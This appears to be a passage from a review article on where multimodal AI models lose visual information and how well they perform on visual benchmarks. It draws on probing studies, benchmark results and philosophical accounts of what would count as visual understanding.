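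The probes read the vectors before the connector merges them, but merging is an unlikely cause of the failure on the 12 by 12 grid, because each cell is larger than a merged block. Writing the output is a more likely cause, because the model has to produce 144 numbers in order and keep track of its position, while the probe labels each cell separately at a location it is given.

Several results fit this explanation. The open models made more mistakes towards the right and bottom of the grid, which they reach later. More colours made dense grids harder for the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder, but they made the task easier for the full model, whose accuracy on a 6 by 6 grid rose from 69.6% with three colours to 82.2% with ten. The study suggests that a model loses its place more easily when many cells look alike. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has the same type of encoder as the 8B version but a larger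 language model, got 62.4% of cells right on the 12 by 12 grid.

The scores for the 32 by 32 grid are less informative because the test limits answers to 2,048 tokens. That allows two tokens for each of the 1,024 cells, barely enough for the digits and commas. GPT-5-mini scored zero, far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that its answers were incomplete or unreadable.

### The right relation and the wrong word

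A model doesn't have to keep its place when the answer is short. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models whether one rendered object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it for every possible order of the options.

They then picked 55 combinations of model, scene type and options in which the model always chose correctly between two relations but failed when a third was added. In one example, a model chose correctly between "left" and "right" but always picked "behind" once that was an option. Across the 55 cases, accuracy fell from 100% to 2.2%.

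Fu and colleagues read only the vision tokens, so their tests couldn't show that the information had reached the point of decision. Ma and colleagues trained linear probes on the final token, using correct answers, and then tested whether the probes could identify the true relation in 7,443 cases in which the model had chosen the added option. The probes' average accuracy was 0.998, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Accuracy was 0.137 with a blank image and 0.245 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

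Adding a third spatial option lowered accuracy by 97.8 percentage points, whereas adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered it by 16.7. Copying the final token's activation from the two-option run into the three-option run could restore the right answer, on average from about 60% of the way through the layers.

They call the problem spatial lexical bias, meaning that certain spatial words draw the model toward choosing them. In one of their controls, the only options were the true relation and the added word, and the models were right just 16.3% of the time. This suggests a slightly different explanation, that the models had trouble with that particular contrast regardless of the number of options.

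A probe can learn from a few hundred examples which layout goes with which label. The model may represent the same layout but connect it to the wrong word, perhaps because it never learned what "behind" looks like in such scenes. Under either explanation, the error comes from the language model. This fits the earlier finding that amplifying position directions corrected some wrong answers.

Training only the language model, on images of a single pair of objects, raised accuracy with three options from 2.2% to 91.7%. With four options, average accuracy rose from 27.8% to 62.1% over six sets of images, including three public ones. So few images seem unlikely to have taught the models much about vision. But the 55 cases are extreme by design, and none of the models has more than about nine billion parameters.

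### Following the image or prior knowledge

Models also fail when a picture contradicts what they learned in training, such as one showing an animal with the wrong number of legs. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model retains such details by reconstructing the image from its last-layer vision tokens. They trained a small transformer and an image generator to do this using only ordinary photographs, then applied them to pictures of altered animals.

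Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% of those from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. Yet all three models had scored close to zero on these animals. The generator had never trained on altered animals, so the unusual number of legs must have come from the vision tokens.

This shows that the information is present, but not that it is in a form the model can use to answer the question. A picture of a five-legged horse shows all five legs, but the model still has to count them. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that fails to count from one that counts correctly and then answers with the usual number. Also, no later layer uses the last layer's vision tokens, so the result shows only that earlier layers hadn't erased the information about the legs.

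A second test measured whether models could follow or ignore an image on request. It used 3,049 items about place or time, colour, count, size and weight. Each question has one answer that fits the altered image and another that fits common knowledge. The model received the question once with an instruction to use only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. An item counts as correct if

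$$P_{\text{use}}(a_{\text{image}}) > P_{\text{use}}(a_{\text{usual}}) \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ignore}}(a_{\text{usual}}) > P_{\text{ignore}}(a_{\text{image}})$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Six models averaged 14.7%. When a sentence stated the same unusual fact in place of the image, they averaged 43.4%.

Random choices would pass both tests on 25% of items, but a model that prefers the same answer under both instructions would pass both on none. The models used the image when told to in 45.7% of cases and ignored it when told to in 68.9%. If these successes were independent, the models would pass both tests on about 31% of items. They passed both on 14.7%, which means that they often kept the same answer whatever the instruction.

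The difference between images and text appeared almost entirely when the models were told to use the evidence, which they did in 73.9% of cases when it was a sentence. When told to ignore the evidence, they did so at nearly the same rate for both. Jiaang Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours text, because the sentence states the answer outright and an image doesn't.

They also found a direction *u* in the final token's activation *h* that controls which source the model follows. With *u* scaled to length one, they replaced whatever *h* contained along that direction with a fixed amount *c*:

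$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

One value of *c* favours the image and another favours prior knowledge. Setting *c* to favour the image, without any instruction in the prompt, raised the average from 14.7% to 37.7%, while steering along a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Fine-tuning reached 52.7%, with large gains on colour and much smaller ones on count and weight. For colour, the evidence had evidently reached the language model but had too little influence on the answer. This resembles what *REVEAL* calls prior override in video. For weight, the model also has to interpret what it sees, such as the tilt of a pair of scales.

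### Where the encoder is the limit

In early 2024 many researchers blamed the encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 150 pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 encodes very differently (below 0.6). Each pair came with a simple question about how the two images differ, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most models answered correctly for both images in a pair less often than they would have by guessing.

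Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation and counting. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7, although each correlation is based on only nine points. Adding DINOv2 features to LLaVA improved its answers, but this advantage was partly built into the test, which consists of images that DINOv2 can tell apart.

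Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, replied that the vectors from CLIP's image encoder can capture a distinction that CLIP as a whole misses. CLIP uses only a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives all the patch vectors from the same frozen encoder. On pairs of photographs that differ only in left and right, LLaVA-1.5 matched both captions correctly for 93.2% of pairs, compared with 1.9% for CLIP. A version of LLaVA trained on CLIP's class token alone scored 8.7%, while a version trained the same way on the patch vectors scored 68.9%.

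On the image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, however, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0% and CLIP scored 14.0%, while guessing would score 25%. Siting Li and colleagues show that the encoder preserves much more information than CLIP uses, but they don't show that it preserves everything needed to answer these questions.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (*Response Wide Shut?*, 2025) found that where the loss occurs depends on the task. They trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder and the connector, then compared the probes' accuracy with the model's. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy at identifying dog breeds was 91.9% for the encoder probe and 88.7% for the connector probe, but only 19.9% for the model. On counting up to four objects, the encoder probe scored 93.0% and the model 81.0%.

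They attribute the loss on breeds to training, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. With a larger language model, LLaVA-NeXT's score on breeds rose from 31.0% at 7 billion parameters to 49.4% at 34 billion, while the encoder probe's accuracy hardly changed.

For spatial relations the pattern was reversed, and the models answered better than the probes. Averaging all patch vectors had hidden the patches' positions from the probes, so the probes probably missed information that the encoder preserved. The result therefore doesn't support Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that models need better encoders.

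Very dense images provide clearer evidence of a limit in the encoder. In *Grid2Matrix*, the probe's accuracy fell to 69.3% for InternVL3.5-8B and 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B on a 64 by 64 grid, where each patch contains four cells. The probes failed in much the same places regardless of the grid's size or the number of colours. Training the encoder as part of a multimodal model reduces these losses, though some of the weak spots remain. On a 32 by 32 grid, a probe on the original SigLIP 2 encoder identified 75.4% of cells correctly, while one on Qwen3-VL's further-trained version identified all of them.

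### What a language model can rebuild

The language model can also repair weak visual features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied this with parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, which are hard to recognise without their surroundings. They applied the logit lens to the vision tokens covering a part and checked how high its name ranked among all the words in the vocabulary *V*:

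$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log |V|}$$

With LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place. The main models averaged 0.8 or more.

The team then used attention knockout to cut the part's patches off from the rest of the image. Doing this only in the language model barely lowered the score, so the part is normally combined with its surroundings mostly in the encoder. Doing it in both the encoder and the language model lowered the score sharply. Doing it only in the encoder let the score recover most of the way, because the language model could still combine the two.

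LLaVA-13B compensated almost entirely for blocking the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, while the smaller models compensated less. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the language model can't replace the work of the first six layers, but their results suggest that it can't replace the work of the middle layers. Blocking the last 18 layers was nearly as harmful as blocking all 24, and most of the damage beyond that caused by blocking the last six came from blocking layers 7 to 18.

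The experiment measures whether a word is readable at a vision token, not whether the model answers correctly. It still makes failures harder to attribute to one component, because the language model can make up for a weak encoder, and the model can still fail when the encoder is good if the language model uses its output poorly.

### Encoder or language model, task by task

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different tasks.

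| Task | Study | Where the study locates the loss | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | Fu and colleagues | Language model | The readout had a trained depth decoder |
| Matching points between photographs | Fu and colleagues | Language model | The readout received the dots' coordinates |
| Copying grids up to 32 × 32 | *Grid2Matrix* | After the encoder | The model has to write a long list in order |
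| Copying grids of 48 × 48 or more | *Grid2Matrix* | Partly the encoder | Several cells can share one patch |
| Choosing among left, right, front and behind | Ma and colleagues | Language model's response to the option words | The 55 cases are extreme by design |
| Colour, count, size, weight, and place or time in altered images | Jiaang Li and colleagues | Language model's use of the image | Redrawing legs isn't counting them |
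| Telling apart images that CLIP confuses | Tong and colleagues | Encoder | The test selects images that DINOv2 can separate |
| Matching captions about left and right | Siting Li and colleagues | CLIP's use of a single vector per image | The photographs are simple |
| Naming dog breeds, counting | Chandhok and colleagues | Language model | Few training examples concern dog breeds |
| Left, right, above and below | Chandhok and colleagues | Encoder | Averaging hid positions from the probe |
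| Recognising parts of animals and people | Takishita and colleagues | Little loss, because the language model repairs much of the damage to the encoder | The test doesn't use the model's answers |

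## What current models can and cannot do on visual tests

A behavioural test scores only a model's answers, so researchers can use it on closed models, whose activations they can't probe, and can give people the same questions. Unlike a comparison with encoder readouts, it doesn't show which part of a model caused an error. A correct answer is evidence of vision only if the model couldn't have found it some other way.

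### What a visual test has to control

A model that correctly says the kettle in a photograph is silver may be relying only on the fact that many kettles are silver. A blind baseline, which tests the model without the image, would reveal this. Such baselines can be high. For example, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a blind score of 42.9% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures.

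A blind baseline can't detect a model guessing from the rest of the picture. If the toaster and the fridge are silver, a model might guess that the kettle is too. Masking tests for this by hiding only the kettle. If the model still answers "silver", it probably didn't get the colour from the kettle. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a similar control by editing objects out of photographs. Covering the object with a plain grey patch is a weaker control, because the patch's outline can reveal the object and the patch makes the picture look unusual.

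Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. A model that has read the colour from the image should give the same answer when the options change order. The models tested by Ma and colleagues often failed a similar check that added a third spatial word to the options.

When a model uses tools on a visual test, its score measures the model and the tools together. A model that can crop and enlarge a kettle in an image receives more vision tokens for it, which can restore detail lost in the first pass. A model that can also run code can measure the kettle's pixels directly. Both are legitimate ways to answer a question.

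A model can answer a question about an image correctly even when it misreads the image. In a preliminary analysis, *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) found that 29% of a leading model's correct answers to reasoning questions contained errors about what the image showed. The paper then introduces a separate perception test with 2,612 questions about generated images.

### BabyVision since January

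BabyVision tests visual skills that people develop in childhood. Chen and colleagues drew on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to define 22 kinds of task. These include finding two identical shapes, following a line through crossings, counting partly hidden blocks and completing patterns. They started with about 4,000 candidate images and kept 388 questions whose answers two experts had independently confirmed. Almost two thirds of the questions have no answer options, so guessing rarely helps.

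Adults scored 94.1% on the test. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model when the test appeared in January 2026, scored 49.7%. The researchers also gave a shorter version to 80 children. On that version, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports scores of about 40% for three-year-olds, 45% for Gemini 3 Pro, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds. The paper's abstract describes the tasks as effortless even for three-year-olds, which is hard to reconcile with their score of 40%.

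Models have since come close to the adult score, at least when they can use tools. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, a model from July 2026, lists BabyVision scores of 85.7% for Kimi K3, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.5% for Claude Fable 5. All three could run Python, which Gemini 3 Pro apparently couldn't in January, so the rise reflects both better models and access to Python. It may also reflect training on similar puzzles, because BabyVision's questions have been public since January.

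Scores on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, suggest that models do much better when they can use tools. The same card gives two scores per model, apparently without and with Python. Kimi K3 solved 23% of the questions at least once in five attempts in the first setting and 41% in the second, while Claude Fable 5 solved 23% and 46%.

*ResVision* (2026) shows the effect of tools on BabyVision more directly. Its method resizes images and lets a model inspect regions while keeping their surroundings in view. The table gives average accuracy for the same four models answering directly and with this method.

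| Type of task | Questions | Direct answer (%) | With inspection (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar details apart | 163 | 42.3 | 78.1 | 35.8 |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 39.7 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Pattern recognition | 51 | 64.1 | 90.4 | 26.3 |
| Visual tracking | 83 | 40.0 | 50.7 | 10.7 |

This raises the average over all 388 questions from about 44% to 72% without any change to the models. Many of the original errors must therefore have come from image detail that the models didn't extract in one pass.

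Tracking gained least, probably because the model has to remember which line it is on at every crossing, and a close view of one crossing doesn't show where the line began. Code may help more, since a program can follow a line pixel by pixel. With Python, Claude Fable 5 got about 37 of the 388 questions wrong. Even if all of those were tracking questions, it would have answered about 46 of the 83 tracking questions correctly, or 55%.

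Some of the models' errors may also come from having to answer in words. People often solve a maze by drawing on it. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. They report promising results on tracking and distinguishing details, but the generators were not reliable overall.

### Inferring what a picture doesn't show

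The answers to BabyVision's questions are visible in the image, whereas *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tests what people infer from a scene, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The test has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. The questions are open-ended, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion the question's writer set.

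People scored 93.1%, while the best model in the October 2026 paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs' leaderboard has since listed Gemini 4 Argon slightly higher, at 55.4%, but each score has a margin of error of about four points. Questions about people's intentions and social roles were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models in the paper.

Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%. That rules out general knowledge as the main source of its correct answers, though it might have scored higher without the images and videos if told to always choose an answer. The prompt for that run told the model not to guess if it lacked information, and many of its correct answers were to questions with only two likely options.

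The selection of questions widened the gap between people and models. Reviewers rejected a question if a sharp close-up would make the answer obvious, or if they didn't all agree on the answer. Only 522 of 3,466 questions passed. People should score highly on questions chosen because people agree about them, so their 93.1% is partly a result of the selection. A model that interpreted scenes as people do would benefit too, so the selection doesn't show that the gap is an artefact. But the 40-point gap is specific to questions of this kind and doesn't measure a general difference between human and machine vision.

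Some reference answers are also debatable. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, which developed the test with Scale AI, includes a painting of a traveller with two dogs. When asked which side of the frame the traveller entered from, three leading models answered "the lower-left side" on every attempt, but the reference answer is the bottom edge. In another example, the same models answered that two more books wouldn't fit on a shelf. The reference answer is that they would fit if someone pushed the other books together.

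### How the errors were labelled

To find out why models fail, Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. They attribute 53% to perception, where the model misread something visible, 41% to latent inference, where it missed or misread something the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts.

These labels are less certain than the percentages make them seem, because Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the image or video. In the bookshelf example, GPT-6 Astra wrote that a book was almost touching the separator. It may have misjudged the gap, or it may have judged the gap correctly but not considered moving the other books. Claude Opus 5 couldn't easily tell which without the photograph.

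The boundary between the first two groups also depends on definitions. The largest single cause, at 21%, is missing the decisive cue, which the study counts as latent inference. Many people would call this a perception failure if the cue was visible, and counting it that way would raise the perception share to as much as 74%.

The researchers also retested four models with tools on a subset of the questions. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% in Claude Code, where it can run programs and inspect images repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% in a similar environment, the best result with tools. The table compares the causes of the four models' errors with and without tools.

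| Cause of error | Group | Errors without tools | Errors with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, person or role | Perception | 181 | 147 |
| Wrong size, distance or fit | Perception | 137 | 105 |
| Wrong facing direction | Perception | 117 | 93 |
| Overlap in the picture taken for alignment in space | Perception | 102 | 101 |
| Missed the decisive cue | Latent inference | 154 | 110 |
| Wrong motion or sequence | Latent inference | 83 | 52 |
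| Hidden quantity, such as weight or tension | Latent inference | 71 | 55 |
| Wrong intention, feeling or relationship | Latent inference | 49 | 35 |
| Viewpoint, line of sight or consequence | Reasoning | 47 | 56 |

Enlarging the image reduced most kinds of error but left one kind of depth error unchanged. In one such question, a shop sign appears above a stop sign in the photograph, and the model has to say whether a letter falling from the shop sign would land on the stop sign. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, although the signs are at different distances from the camera. Enlarging the photograph makes both signs sharper but leaves them lined up, so the model still has to work out their distances. The error resembles a tendency that Min and colleagues found in smaller models to judge distance by height in the image.

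### Simple questions, asked more than once

Some questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense might make a careful person hesitate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions that are easy for people and that it would be surprising to fail. One question is how many of the mugs of coffee in an image have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 text and image prompts in groups of four closely related variants, which allow a systematic check of how rewording affects performance.

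The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of single prompts correctly. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The fall sounds like evidence that small changes confuse the models, but most of it may be arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that strike at random, gets four prompts in a row right in

$$0.97^4 = 0.885$$

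or 88.5% of cases. The lower score mainly shows how quickly rare errors add up, which matters to anyone who relies on a model for the same task every day.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers in the study, though that share also depends on how many of the prompts are visual. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Still, a failure rate of a few percent on visual questions is much lower than BabyVision's results suggested in January. By November 2026, the best models usually answered simple questions about a picture correctly but occasionally missed one that nearly anyone would get right.

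### Drawing floor plans

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model receives about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and has to draw its floor plan. No photograph shows the whole layout, so the model has to recognise the same room from different angles and work out which doors lead where. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497.

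The score mostly measures which rooms connect. Half of it is the Jaccard similarity between the model's set of connections *A* and the true set *B*:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an apartment has doors from the hall to the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, and from the kitchen to the living room. A model draws doors from the hall to the kitchen, bedroom and living room. Together the two plans contain five distinct connections, and they share two of them, so *J* is 0.4. Most of the rest of the score depends on the number of rooms and doors and how many doors each room has. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random baseline gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1.

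The task asks for room sizes, but none of the six parts of the score compares them. The scoring also accepts rotated and mirrored plans, so a model that swapped left and right throughout an apartment could still get full marks. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models capture left–right relations, which much of the research on spatial representations examines.

The tie with people is also inexact. The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, and people were far from perfect on those. Models can keep notes from one apartment to the next and record what typical layouts look like. A model could use this knowledge, such as that a bathroom usually opens onto a hall, to earn points without careful use of the photographs. A baseline model that drew typical plans without seeing the photographs would measure this effect, which a random baseline does not.

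Despite these reservations, a high score still requires combining many views into one layout, which is harder than anything in a test of single photographs. El Banani and colleagues could seldom match points between very different views of a room using features from older encoders. Current models evidently compensate for much of this weakness, perhaps by recognising furniture and reasoning about it in words.

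### Reading scientific images

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, such as reading the molecular weight of a protein from a spot on a gel. Models can run code and inspect the image any number of times, and a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in all three runs. In the November 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest with 103 questions (64%), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

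The strict rule affects the ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45% of them every time. Under BabyVision's rule, which averages over three runs, the two models would probably score closer together.

On the protein question, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the gel once, looked at it and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, but it measured pixel positions and calculated the weight from them. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and still got it wrong, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it. The two correct answers count equally, even though the second relied largely on calculation. Artificial Analysis also describes models that interpret the images without native vision, presumably by examining the pixels through code. A model can therefore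 score well on this test without good vision tokens, and a low score doesn't prove that its tokens are poor, since many questions need knowledge of laboratory methods.

### Why the scores differ

Three models appear both on Moonshot's card and in the paper on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

| Model | BabyVision, with Python (%) | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 34.5 |
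| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 25.5 |

People score about 93% or 94% on both tests, so general difficulty can't explain the gap. Access to tools explains some of it, but when Guo and colleagues gave models tools, scores rose by about 5 to 20 points and no model scored above 60%. Strict grading can't explain much, because 71.5% of the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense have a single criterion. Most of the rest is probably due to differences in what the questions require and to the opportunity developers have had since January to train on puzzles like BabyVision's.

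The tests isolate different abilities, and none of them isolates vision completely:

| Test | What it mainly tests | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Comparing shapes, tracing lines and imagining solid objects | Python, in the recent scores |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Judging fit, depth, intention and consequence from everyday scenes | Agreement with the reviewers |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Reliability on simple questions | Text prompts that need no vision |
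| *Blueprint-Bench 2* | Combining views into a plan of connected rooms | Knowledge of typical apartments |
| *VIALS-AA* | Finding and measuring evidence in scientific images | Code and scientific knowledge |

A model can check its answers to BabyVision's puzzles and to questions about many of the scientific images by measuring, and it can learn the regular structure of floor plans. With enough attempts and a programming language, it can turn such questions into ones it is good at. This is harder when the question is who is paying least attention in a photograph of a meeting, because the model has to decide which details matter before it can enlarge or measure any of them.

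The results would be easier to compare if researchers ran one current model on all five tests under the same conditions, with and without tools and with the relevant region hidden. For example, if hiding the bathroom doors in an apartment's photographs barely changed the model's floor plan, Gemini 4 Carbon's tie with people would reflect knowledge of apartments more than spatial vision.

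## What would count as visual understanding

Current models draw floor plans about as well as people do, but they misjudge whether a letter falling from a shop sign in a photograph would land on the stop sign below it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) observes that such uneven results raise two opposite questions, namely how a system could succeed at the one task without understanding and how it could fail at the other if it understood anything. Freeborn adds that machine-learning researchers often avoid the word "understanding" as too vague and argue instead about stand-ins, such as whether a model generalises or memorises.

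### Four criteria

Those who do define visual understanding ask for some combination of reliable answers, an internal structure that mirrors the scene, answers that depend on that structure, and success when a scene contradicts expectation.

Answering reliably is not enough for visual understanding, because a large enough lookup table could do it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a table of memorised sums would not make a system competent at addition, since it would fail on any new sum. The accompanying table shows how the four conditions in Freeborn's definition apply to a question about a photograph.

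| Freeborn's condition | For "Is the dog left of the cat?" | Evidence in multimodal models |
|---|---|---|
| The system contains an adequate model of the target | Some activations record where each object is | Probes and spatial IDs |
| The model tracks the property without memorising it | The record is right for new objects and layouts | IDs averaged over rendered objects also work on photographs |
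| Stable links connect the model to the target | The same place in the image produces the same kind of record | Mirroring the encoder's position codes usually mirrors the answer |
| The system derives the property from the model | The answer depends on the record | Adding or subtracting IDs changes the answer |

To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn compares description lengths. A hypothesis *H* captures structure in the data *D* only if

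$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where *L* is the number of bits in the shortest description. Suppose two objects occupy different cells of a 4 by 4 grid. There are 240 possible arrangements, and in 192 of them one object is further left. A system could store all 192 answers, or it could store a column number for each of the 16 cells and subtract one from the other. The second method is shorter and works at once for an object the system has never met.

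However, a shortcut can also compress data better than a list does. The rule "higher in the picture means further away" compresses most photographs quite well, but Freeborn doesn't count it as understanding because it follows a surface feature of the data. Only scenes that break the rule, such as the tunnels rendered by Min and colleagues, can distinguish a model that uses it from one that grasps depth.

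### What a map adds to a correlation

An activation that rises whenever a dog is on the left carries information about the dog, just as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this old idea to probing. But a set of 16 detectors, one for each grid cell, would identify the dog's cell without indicating how far that cell is from the cat's.

A structural representation does more. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes it as a mapping that preserves relations. If *f*(*p*) is the internal state for place *p*, then for some relation *R* between internal states,

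$$p \text{ is left of } q \iff f(p)\, R\, f(q)$$

*R* can be a non-spatial relation, such as "has a smaller value along this direction". Williams's example is the rat hippocampus, where cells that respond to adjacent places strongly excite each other. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these links to find the shortest path to a goal.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call the similarity between a map and its target a "fuel of success", meaning the system succeeds because the map is accurate. They argue that this distinguishes maps from detectors. Critics reply that a detector also works by corresponding to something, so maps have no special claim to meaning. Even if the critics are right, a system can use a map to work out relations it never stored separately, as the second method for the grid does.

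Internal states can resemble something in the world by chance, so resemblance alone shows little. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, for example, and their shades might happen to mirror some arrangement in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Williams therefore sets two tests. *Causal sensitivity* requires that later processing respond to the relation between the internal states. *Success relevance* requires that the system do better at its task the more closely that relation matches the target. A frog's neural activity could happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy and even guide its behaviour, but the match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* likewise requires that a correspondence be used, and so be usable, before it can contribute to meaning.

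### Does a steerable direction represent space?

The case that models understand what they see is strongest for location, because the markers on object words (their spatial IDs) form a rough grid and can steer a model's answers. These markers are also wrong more often when the model gets left and right wrong. That would meet a requirement set by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that, for Harding, a representation must be able to misrepresent, so that it can explain failures as well as successes.

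The argument depends on the inference that a direction represents space if it changes the model's answer. But a direction that changes "left" to "right" might only make one word more likely. It could also belong to an organised family, Shea's (2023) term in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* for a set of internal states in which similar states carry similar contents, as when similar firing rates stand for similar numbers of items. Shea distinguishes this from structural representation. Neighbouring places could have similar markers without any later layer comparing them.

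Kang and colleagues' results suggest that models compare objects' positions. The researchers asked whether one object was near another or far from it, and moved the first object's marker to the right. This made "far" more likely if the second object was on the left, and "near" more likely if it was on the right. A simple push towards one word can't explain these opposite effects. Moving a marker to a place between two other objects also made the model more likely to agree that the marker's object was between them.

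A stricter test would add the same vector *v* to the markers of both objects. If the model compares positions, it should respond to the difference

$$(\Delta_{dog} + v) - (\Delta_{cat} + v) = \Delta_{dog} - \Delta_{cat}$$

The answer to "Is the dog left of the cat?" should therefore stay the same, while the answer to "Is the dog in the left half of the picture?" should change.

Causal evidence also has to be hard to obtain by accident. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that interventions succeeded more than 80% of the time even in networks with random weights, when researchers used a flexible enough non-linear map to choose what to change. Kang and colleagues largely avoid this objection because their markers are plain averages and they compared them with noise.

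An intervention that affects the next token may still not change the answers a model writes out. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) built similar markers for the four quadrants of a picture in ten models and measured how often they changed the preferred answer letter. In Janus-Pro-7B, under one prompt, the markers did so 40 percentage points more often than random vectors. But when the model wrote full answers, steering with the markers did not change its accuracy.

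Williams warns that a text model's activations might match the relations between colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, which in turn match the colours. Something similar could happen with images. The markers form a grid that matches the picture, but the picture only partly matches the scene, since two signs that touch in a photograph may be 20 metres apart. The evidence supports a representation of the picture's layout, at least in models that pass tests like the one with "near" and "far", but not yet a representation of the space that the picture shows.

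### Priors, children and human-like errors

Sceptics point first to answers that depend more on language than on the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models given no image described one anyway, and that these descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with an image present. A fluent description is therefore poor evidence that a model has used an image. But this doesn't show that models ignore the images they are given. To show that, researchers have to change the image and find that the answer stays the same.

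Relying on expectation isn't a fault in itself. When an image and a text disagree, an ideal observer weights each by its reliability *r*:

$$w_{\text{image}} = \frac{r_{\text{image}}}{r_{\text{image}} + r_{\text{text}}}$$

If the image is three times as reliable as the text, it should get a weight of 0.75. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested six vision-language models and two robot policies (models that control a robot) in this way. As the reliability of a cue changed, the systems that used it adjusted its weight in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as the ideal observer would. Many answers copied the text. It is fair to criticize models for giving language too much weight, though how much varies a great deal.

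Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) found, in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, that the models they tested could identify the things in a diagram but had trouble with the relations between them. Much of the models' apparent success with relations came from background knowledge. A structural representation should supply these relations, so this finding bears on understanding more directly than a low overall score does. However, it is limited to diagrams and models from 2024.

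*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, arguing that multimodal models have "behavioral adequacy", meaning they produce plausible text, but lack internal models of what they perceive. Its evidence includes a study in which GPT-4V relied mostly on textual associations when predicting how people would judge what they perceive. That finding is about behaviour, but a claim about what a model lacks internally needs evidence from its internals. The probes and interventions on location are evidence against the general claim, but they don't settle whether models internally represent depth or physical causes.

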